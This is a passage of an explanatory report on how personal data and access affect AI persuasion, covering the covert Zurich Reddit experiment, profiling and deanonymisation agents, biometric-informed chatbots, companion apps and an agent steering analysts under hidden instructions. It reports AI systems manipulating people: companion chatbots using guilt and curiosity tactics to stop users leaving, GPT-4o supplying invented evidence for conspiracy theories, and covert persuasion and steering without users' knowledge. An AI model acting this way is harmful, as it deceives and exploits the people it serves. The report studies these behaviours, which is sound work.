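The University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum ChangeMyView also tested personalisation. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers four months of AI-written replies to posts. Users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, even partly, so the researchers could count how often the replies persuaded someone.

For each post, one of three systems wrote the reply. The generic system saw only the post. The personalised system also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their recent posts and comments. The third system had further training on replies that had earned deltas. Each system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

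| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on past successful replies | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% |

The generic system was about six times as successful as ordinary users, and the profile added only 1.2 percentage points. However, the researchers had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, which left 478, or about 160 for each system. With so few posts, the margin of error for the difference between personalised and generic replies is about 8 percentage points either way. The experiment shows that the system could succeed without a profile, but the sample is too small to rule out that a profile helps.

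The comparison may also understate the value of personal information. People on this forum explain what they think and why, so even the generic system had more information about its target than an advertiser usually would. The five traits were guesses, and any wrong ones may have made the replies less persuasive.

The researchers deceived users who had not agreed to take part, and had a model guess some people's ethnicity and politics without asking them. They also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

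The researchers replied that telling users would have made the study impossible, and that someone had checked every comment for harm before it went up. But this check is no substitute for consent, and the researchers could at least have consulted the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first.

A university ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but initially defended the project, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. The committee later said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. As a result, there is only a short summary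 of the most realistic test of AI personalisation so far.

### Why choosing the right message adds little

A simple model shows why a profile may add so little even when the persuader uses it well. Suppose a persuader has *k* messages and can send only one. Finding a message that works better on everybody doesn't require a profile, so assume that all the messages work equally well on average but differ in how well they work on a particular person. An argument about cost, for example, may move one person 2 points more than average and another 2 points less. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these differences.

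The persuader uses the profile to predict how well each message will work on this person. Let *r* be the correlation between the predicted and true effects, where 0 means worthless predictions and 1 means perfect ones. If a message's predicted effect is one standard deviation above average, its true effect will be only *r* × *s* points above average, because part of the prediction is error.

The persuader then sends the message with the highest prediction. If predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of *k* predictions will be *m* standard deviations above average, where *m* is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 messages, *m* is about 1.54. The expected gain over an untargeted message is therefore

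gain ≈ *r* × *s* × *m*

With *s* = 2 points, *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the gain is 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points. The table shows how the gain changes with these values.

| Differences between people (*s*) | Accuracy of prediction (*r*) | Number of messages (*k*) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 (perfect) | 10 | 3.1 |
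| 2 | 1 (perfect) | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 9.2 |

An AI system can write a thousand messages as easily as ten, but choosing from a thousand only about doubles the gain. Even perfect predictions add little if people respond to the same messages in similar ways. With *s* = 2, a persuader who could predict exactly how someone would react to each of 1,000 messages would gain 6.5 points, which is far from unlimited influence.

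If the 0.43 points in the levers study came from choosing the best of 10 messages, the formula gives an *r* × *s* of about 0.28. That could mean *s* is 2 and *r* is 0.14, or *r* is 0.3 and *s* is a little under 1. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages, which means a small *s*. Their data can't rule out that people differ more but the models were bad at predicting how.

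The model allows the persuader only one message. This could overstate the benefit of personalisation, because a chatbot may have time to use all ten.

### Data that could matter more

Better data could raise *r* by making predictions more accurate. Demographic facts predict only roughly how someone will respond to an argument. Two 45-year-old women with the same job and party may oppose a new housing estate, one because of traffic and the other because she distrusts the developer. A persuader who knows the reason knows which objection to answer. A record of which arguments have changed a person's mind before might help even more.

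In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used a person's earlier posts and comments to try to predict which replies on ChangeMyView would change their mind. They trained one model to search this history for relevant material and another to summarise what it found. For a post about healthcare, the first model might search for signs that the user values individual freedom over collective benefit.

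Accuracy here is the chance that a model would score a successful reply above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The profiles raised the accuracy of one large model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 65.4 to 68.3 per cent. This is like raising *r* from 0.27 to 0.32, assuming for simplicity that scores follow a bell curve and that successful and unsuccessful replies are equally common. In the earlier example, with *s* = 2 and 10 messages, that increase would add only about 0.15 points.

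With another model, GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the same measure fell slightly, from 64.2 to 63.0 per cent. In most cases, its accuracy was even lower with less selective summaries of people's histories. So a persuader with a large amount of data still has to find the small part that is relevant to the question. Better models may get more out of the same history, but these results suggest that people's reactions are hard to predict even from hundreds of their own comments.

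Richer data could also raise *s* by letting the persuader write messages that would work on one person and almost nobody else. This is difficult on political questions, where an argument about a policy's cost is much the same whoever hears it. It is easier when the message concerns someone's private circumstances. A loan offer timed for the evening before rent is due would have no effect on someone with money in the bank.

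None of the experiments above gave the AI system private details such as debts, medical records, private messages or the names of relatives, so their results are weak evidence about fraud, where a true detail can make a lie believable. Secrets can also make blackmail possible, but blackmail is coercion and requires no skill at persuasion.

The formula may not apply to such cases, because it assumes that the effects of messages follow a bell curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a caller claims to be holding a parent's daughter in a Lisbon police station and demands money for her release. Perhaps 1 in 10,000 parents called at random pays, compared with 1 in 50 when the caller rings only parents whose daughters are in Lisbon and knows the daughters' names. Most parents still would not pay, but the profile has made the call 200 times as effective without revealing anything about their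 personalities.

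## What a system can learn about a person by itself

A system that starts without a profile of a person can build one. It can ask questions, guess the person's traits from what they write, look them up online, or read their earlier conversations. It could even get their pulse from a watch or headset. A system without a profile can find out much of what matters by talking to people, which may be one reason supplied profiles have added so little in experiments. There is good evidence that AI systems can learn about people in most of these ways, but much less evidence that the knowledge makes them more persuasive.

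### What people volunteer

The least intrusive way for a system to learn about a person is to ask. In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. For example, someone who doubted the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave might learn that it had a rod along its top edge. These conversations produced the lasting 20 per cent fall in belief mentioned earlier.

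*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments with 2,193 US adults, which changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why this works. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the average rating started at about 81.

| Experiment and model | Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First, GPT-4 | Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
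| First, GPT-4 | AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| First, GPT-4 | AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| First, GPT-4 | People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First, GPT-4 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First, GPT-4 | AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second, GPT-5.2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second, GPT-5.2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
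| Second, GPT-5.2 | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other changes may have had small effects that the first experiment missed, because it could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. A single message kept about 79 per cent of the effect, so the AI system needed little back-and-forth once it had a person's reasons.

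In every version, the AI system knew which theory the person believed and why, so the experiments can't show how much that knowledge contributed. Costello, Rabb and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they compared a conversation about the person's own theory with a list of known facts that was the same for everybody. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, while the list reduced it by about 1 point in each.

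Facts that address a person's own theory therefore seem to work much better than facts in general. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the list also contained no arguments and people couldn't ask questions about it.

This result seems to conflict with the levers study, in which giving models a person's own explanation of their opinion hardly helped. But participants in that study whose model lacked the explanation could type it in their first message. The topics also differed. A model can guess most of the common objections to a new tax, but it can't rebut a conspiracy theory until it identifies which one the person believes.

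A system can use the reasons a person volunteers just as well to mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. A version with almost no safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions.

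One participant rated the theory that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails at 49. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant rated it at 99. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered the rating to 10.

For undecided people, creating a false belief seems to be about as easy as removing one. But arguing against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when the model argued for it. Corrections more than reversed the average rise in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise to 4.6 points, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

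### Traits inferred from conversation

People can also unintentionally reveal their plans, travel, opinions and personal circumstances through casual questions to a chatbot, according to research described in University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026). For example, if someone asks for cheap meals for one and a week later asks how to divide a joint savings account, they have probably separated from a partner.

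AISI compared people and AI systems at this kind of inference in a guessing game with 5,060 conversations. Humans were correct 53 per cent of the time, the best general-purpose models about 57 per cent, and a model with extra training for the task up to 74 per cent. How impressive these scores are depends on the score from blind guessing, which would be 50 per cent if there were two equally likely answers. In that case, humans would have learned almost nothing and the general-purpose models not much more. The specially trained model's score suggests that a company with many conversations and the right answers to train on could build a system that makes these inferences better than an ordinary chatbot does.

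Even at 74 per cent accuracy, about one guess in four is wrong, and a message tailored to a false profile can be less persuasive than an untailored one. By the formula in the previous section, a persuader who is right 74 per cent of the time benefits on average if a wrong guess reduces persuasion by less than 2.8 times what a right guess adds. At 57 per cent, the limit is 1.3 times.

Accuracy also depends on what people talk about. Someone asking for help with a spreadsheet would reveal much less than someone discussing their mental health. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used 240 synthetic conversations about mental health. A model inferred an average of nine facts from each, such as age, marital status or details of the person's mental health. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of its top three was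 right 94.3 per cent of the time. It did better on demographic facts than on mental health, probably because people tend to state their age or sex outright.

Older and simpler systems can also infer personal traits from what people write. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred people's attributes from past dialogues better than human annotators did. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found signs of sensitive traits in Reddit comments using logistic regression, a statistical method much older and simpler than a language model.

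None of these studies tested whether the inferences made persuasion more effective. The covert Reddit experiment did, and using the guessed traits made no detectable difference to how persuasive the messages were.

### Public traces

A persuader that can search the web can learn about a person from sources outside the conversation. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as web search by itself) could identify the person behind an anonymous account.

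Researchers tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They gave the agent a summary of what each person had written, with names and links removed. The agent put a name to 251 of the users and was right about 226, or 67 per cent of all 338. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, identifying between 25 and 52 per cent of them. But it appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that had been partly redacted to protect them.

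A persuader that knows a person's name can search for more information about them. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on people entirely from publicly searchable sources. The agent answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and typically estimated that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile each one.

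Some of the findings came from combining facts that looked harmless separately. The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which contained the street's initials and the house number. It pieced together the dates of another volunteer's relationships and found that two overlapped, revealing an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. A third volunteer was surprised that the agent had identified their father, since neither of them had ever mentioned the connection publicly.

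The lower cost matters more than the cleverness, because a good investigator could always have done this for a rich or famous target. Suppose a fraudster hopes to take £5,000 from each victim, and research on a target raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. The research is then worth £100. Thirty hours of an investigator's time at £40 an hour would cost £1,200, so it would make sense only for very wealthy targets. At one-eighteenth of the price, it would cost £67 and pay for itself with ordinary people. (Apart from the 30 hours and the one-eighteenth, these figures are invented.)

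Paleka and colleagues measured what the agent could find out but did not test how a persuader could use it. Knowing about an affair or a hidden relative would probably help more with blackmail or impersonation than with a political argument.

### Saved conversations and phones

Many chatbots keep a record of what their users have told them. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot study, examined what chatbots could report about people from their ongoing conversations. The chatbots listed guesses as well as facts, and their accuracy seemed to depend more on the kind and amount of information in the conversations than on how often people used the system. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a year, to discuss a medical diagnosis and a divorce, may reveal more than someone who uses it every day to convert recipe measurements.

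A phone holds even more, and its owner may not realise what an app can learn from it. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that asked for access to people's photos, contacts, calendar, reminders and current location. The app sent this data to language models, which guessed sensitive facts about the owner and explained each guess.

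The app took only ten photos from each phone, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private" or "secret". It treated the place that appeared most often in the photos' location data as the person's home. Contact lists also revealed personal details, because people often note where they know someone from. An entry such as "John Smith, Tinder" shows that the owner has used a dating app.

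In a study of 465 participants, the models often made accurate and invasive inferences, including some about the participants' friends and relatives. After seeing the results, participants were less willing to share such data. Radway and colleagues believe the study understates the risk, because a commercial data broker would have more computing power and could use every photo.

A record can also show changes in a person's life, which a list of traits can't. A calendar may show that someone has just lost a job or has a hospital appointment on Monday, and a persuader could time its message around that event. Nobody in this study tried to persuade the participants, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

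### Heart rate and pupil size

A persuader could also watch how a person's body reacts during the conversation. Heart rate and pupil size might show, before someone replies, that an argument has annoyed or interested them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors.

Each participant chose four topics on which they had a clear opinion, such as AI ethics or the cost of living. They had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against them in replies of no more than two sentences. In two of the conversations, but not the others, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell from the equipment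 which conversations used the measurements.

People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without them (26 per cent). A shift of one point on a seven-point scale counted as movement. People hardened against the chatbot in six conversations in each group. Wei and colleagues left out three conversations in which the person had started from a neutral position.

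On average, people moved 0.57 points further when the model had the signals (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 1.07). On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 9.5 points (interval 1 to 18). The estimate is more than 20 times the average gain from a profile in the levers study, but the low end of the interval is only about twice that gain, and small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

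Participants also rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. When they didn't know about the sensing, the average was 3.75 with the signals and 2.33 without them. After the researchers told them about it, the ratings fell and the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may have caused these changes, but the researchers always told participants halfway through, so the changes could also have come from people tiring of the chatbot or choosing weaker topics for the later conversations. The ratings dropped suddenly at the halfway point instead of declining steadily, which fits disclosure better than tiredness but doesn't prove that disclosure caused the drop.

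People's opinions, however, moved towards the chatbot's about as much after the disclosure as before it. The 53 and 26 per cent figures combine conversations from before and after the disclosure. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The biggest problem is that Wei and colleagues gave the model extra instructions along with the signals, telling it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone, and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. The other conversations had neither the signals nor these instructions, so either could have caused the difference.

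In a preliminary test, four researchers compared replies that GPT-4 Turbo had written under different conditions, without knowing which was which. They saw signs that the model was adapting to emotion in 99.6 per cent of judgements when it had both signals of emotion and an instruction to use them, 15.1 per cent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 per cent when it had only the signals. So the data affected what the model wrote, but the test doesn't show that the model read people's emotions correctly or that adapting to them made it more persuasive.

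The chatbot may have been more persuasive with the body's signals simply because it made more statements and asked questions less often. About 68 per cent of its replies contained a question when it had the signals, compared with 92 per cent when it did not. A developer could get that effect by adding one line to its instructions. To test whether the signals matter, researchers could give the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people equally well, the real measurements would be adding nothing.

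### A simulation of the individual

With enough information about a person, a persuader could try to build a model of that person. It might then test a thousand messages on the model and send only the best one.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues tested how closely a language model can simulate a real person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would.

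The simulations matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations based only on demographic facts scored 71 per cent by the same measure, so two hours of interview added 14 percentage points.

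The study did not test persuasion, and there is no good evidence yet that such simulations make a persuader more effective. The survey measured what people already thought, but a persuader has to predict what would change their minds. A simulation may correctly predict that a woman opposes a charge on cars in the city centre without showing which of ten arguments would persuade her. Predicting that is hard even with a long record of someone's comments, as Park, Park and colleagues found with ChangeMyView.

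Practising on a simulation can also mislead the persuader. When it picks the best of a thousand messages, it will tend to pick one whose effect the simulation overestimates. In the earlier model, the effects of different messages on a particular person have a spread of 2 points, and the correlation between predicted and true effects is 0.3. If the simulated effects have the same spread as the real ones, the winning message will look about 6.5 points better than average on the simulation but will be only about 1.9 points better with the real person.

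### The case for withholding data

People who worry about AI manipulation sometimes conclude that they should give AI systems as little personal data as possible. Someone who shares less is harder to predict and harder to deceive using true details about them. Sharing is also difficult to undo, and a better future model may find things in old messages that current systems can't.

People often say it's too late to withhold personal data. Most adults have already left years of posts, emails and purchases on other people's computers, and later data adds less and less. Suppose each doubling of the data adds the same amount to what a system can learn about someone. After 20 years, a person's records have doubled 4.3 times since the first year. Another year adds only 0.07 of a doubling, so withholding it would reduce what the system could learn beyond the first year's data by less than 2 per cent.

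The logarithm is only a guess, but the argument is reasonable for stable traits such as personality or general political outlook. It is much weaker for facts that are new or secret. Twenty years of emails won't reveal that someone's daughter flew to Lisbon this morning, or that they missed a loan payment yesterday. Such details make a fraud believable or an offer well timed. Data also goes out of date as people change jobs, partners and opinions. Withholding data therefore offers little protection against a persuasive argument but considerably more against a targeted scam.

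Who has the data also matters. Any system can read a public post, but a private message may be available to only one company, so keeping something private still reduces the number of persuaders who can use it.

People also can't control most of what others reveal about them. A friend's contact list may contain their number and workplace, and a relative's post may reveal where they grew up. They can't hide everything from a system whose help they need, either. The borrower on the lender's website can't get sensible advice about a loan without disclosing an income, and a person arguing with a chatbot has to give some reasons. Using separate accounts for different parts of life makes the information in them harder to connect, but it is inconvenient, and Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that a person's writing may identify them anyway.

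For these reasons, some proposals put the burden on companies and governments. Paleka and colleagues argue that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Radway and colleagues want phones to keep warning people that an app can see their photos and what it could infer from them. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says a personalised system may infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, as when a tutoring program works out a pupil's religion from their schoolwork. Developers then need a legal basis for handling those facts, even though nobody supplied them.

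The ICO also recommends technical protections such as federated learning, which can reduce how much personal data developers collect to train a model, and differential privacy, which adds noise to hide whether any one person's data was used. These methods protect training data, though they sometimes make the model less useful. They don't stop a chatbot from drawing conclusions about the person it is talking to. Preventing it from using those conclusions to manipulate the person would take rules about how a system may use what it learns, so that a borrower could tell an assistant about their debts without helping a lender sell them a worse loan.

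## What access to a person's time and surroundings adds

Most experiments so far gave a persuader a few minutes with a stranger who had agreed to talk. Some persuaders have much more access, such as months of contact, a role in the person's work, or control of their inbox and bank card. Over days and weeks, people grow more attached to a chatbot and tell it more about themselves. They also readily follow an AI system that is helping them with a task. But there is no good evidence yet on whether months of access would let a system get someone to do something they would otherwise refuse to do.

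### Six kinds of access

Imagine a persuader that wants a retired teacher to move £40,000 of savings into a particular fund. It has one well-written message and no information about him. Its chance of success still depends on what access it has:

- **Attention.** An advert beside a news article may get two seconds of his time. An assistant that he has opened to ask about pensions may get twenty minutes.
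- **Repeated contact.** A system that talks to him every day can come back to an objection after he has slept on it, or wait for a day when he is worried about inflation.
- **Trust.** If the assistant has been right about his boiler and his tax return, he may act on its view of the fund without checking.
- **A borrowed identity.** The same words carry more weight if they seem to come from his sister or his bank.
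- **Control over what else he sees.** An assistant that summarises the news for him can leave out an article about the fund's losses.
- **Power to reward or act.** A persuader with money can offer him £500 to switch. One with access to his account can fill in the form, or simply make the transfer.

These often occur together, since daily contact tends to build trust. The power to act differs from the others because the teacher's opinion of the fund doesn't matter if the assistant moves the money itself.

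Timing alone could make repeated contact effective. Say the message has a 20 per cent chance of working on the one day a month when the teacher is worried about inflation, and a 0.1 per cent chance on any other day. Sent once, on a random day, it has about a 0.8 per cent chance of working. Sent every day for 30 days, it has about a 22 per cent chance of working at least once. These figures are invented, and they assume that he doesn't get annoyed and block the sender. A system that could tell when he was worried, perhaps from bodily signals, would need to send the message only once to have a 20 per cent chance.

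Contact is useful only if the persuader can raise the subject, which the covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment could not do.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how repeated contact with a chatbot affects a person's relationship with it. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

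The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it at different strengths. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the person. The researchers randomly assigned which version each participant got, whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier ones.

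In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. People's sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and by slightly more with the friendlier versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be a reaction to the ending more than a steady growth in attachment. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on.

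At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which works out to about 28 per cent.

That comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one. People may also have said goodbye partly out of politeness, since the coldest version got many goodbyes too. But those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't (66 points versus 36), so the goodbyes probably reflect some real attachment.

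For 23 per cent of participants, attachment rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because two trends can rise or fall in four combinations, and random fluctuations would put about a quarter of people in this one. The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more in every 11. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a summary of a talk, describes the institute's findings as "addiction-like", but nobody in the study received a diagnosis, and the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

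The study measures how access grows, not what a persuader could do with it, because the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone. Several of the changes would help a persuader, though. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more, including by acting on its advice, than people who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7 to 10 points over the month. The gap in their willingness to share personal information grew from 4 to 9 points. People who had the friendlier versions were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation.

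The one belief that did change was that AI systems are conscious. After a month, people who had talked to the friendlier versions agreed with it more, by about 5 points. After a single conversation, the difference was about 1 point and could have been due to chance. The model may have shifted this belief by talking as if it had feelings, without arguing for it.

Memory made little difference to most of these results, although people could easily tell whether the chatbot had it. Even without memory, the friendlier versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the colder ones, which suggests that people can mistake a chatbot's warmth for knowledge about them.

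### Five days of relationship advice

Another experiment separated the effect of repeated contact from that of personal data. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from day to day. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the third, it had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, personality and habits.

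Over the five days, all the groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personal data had little effect on these changes. People felt no closer to a chatbot that had their life story than to one that started each day with no information about them.

Repeated contact is the most likely cause, but the experiment can't prove it because there was no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot. About 10 per cent of participants also dropped out, and they may have been the people who liked the chatbot least.

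Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice, by between a third and half of a standard deviation on the first day for both personalised versions compared with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest that people find it intrusive when a system seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That can't explain the result for the version with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. Both versions had the same instructions on how to personalise replies, so the instructions may have put people off more than the data did. Willingness rose faster with the profile version than with the ordinary chatbot, and the gap had narrowed considerably by the end.

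The chatbot's memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages grew by about 0.25 a day with the chatbot that remembered and 0.16 with the one that didn't, although people did not report being any more open. This finding was exploratory, and the difference in the overall average fell just short of statistical significance. If the finding holds up, the personal information a system remembers would help it collect more.

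By the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the groups that used the ordinary chatbot and the chatbot with memory. Five days is too short to show that anyone stopped talking to their friends. But friends often notice bad advice, so a system that gradually replaced them would gain some control over what else a person hears without hiding anything.

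### Getting someone to stay

A persuader that already has someone's attention may try to keep it. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user 200 times on each of six apps. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a chatbot, said it was leaving, and recorded the reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, used none. The tactics appeared after these short conversations, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

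De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the reply each person received.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
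| It complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

According to the paper's summary, the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but there was almost no engagement after an ordinary farewell. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of that effect, and enjoyment none of it. Others replied out of annoyance or politeness. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people said again that they were leaving.

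The comparison probably exaggerates how much manipulation adds, because an ordinary farewell ends the conversation, while a promise of one more thing gives the person a reason to reply. An honest question, such as whether they wanted a reminder tomorrow, might also have kept some of them talking, but the experiment didn't include a reply of that kind.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked just as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. The tactic depended on the chatbot being there when the person was leaving. Fifteen minutes is much shorter than a year with a companion, though, and guilt might work much better on someone who feels they are abandoning a friend.

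Some tactics could drive users away. When 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, the needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to give up the app, but the curiosity tactic, which had kept people longest, did not. A company that wanted more of people's time would therefore do best with the tactic they object to least. Each extra minute also gives a persuader more chances to bring up something else.

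### Advice from a system that helps with the work

An assistant that does part of a person's job has a different kind of access, because the person sees the problem partly through the assistant's work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts then recommended whether to expand or end a paid advice programme for farmers.

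The analysts had to make four decisions in which either option was defensible. One was whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision and in the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side. It had to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

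Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. They would have matched the coin half the time by chance, so the agent seems to have changed about 36 of every 50 decisions that would have gone the other way. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, as Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*.

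The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, also describes how the analysts explained their decisions. In their justifications, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Someone who repeats an argument may have been convinced because it was a good one. But the analyst would probably have given the opposite reasons if the coin had landed the other way. When a question is finely balanced, a persuader can get whichever answer they want by giving only honest arguments for that side.

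The decisions also had a cumulative effect. In an exploratory analysis of only 50 people, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent's direct argument for one final recommendation had no statistically significant effect, so most of its influence on the outcome may have come through the smaller choices that led up to it, which someone reviewing only the last step would have missed.

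The distance, in the sense used earlier, was short because neither option was wrong and the analysts had little reason to resist. They knew statistics but not farming, and had no personal stake. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial also didn't compare the agent with a human colleague, or with an AI system that gave the same advice without doing any of the work, so it can't show how much the agent's role contributed.

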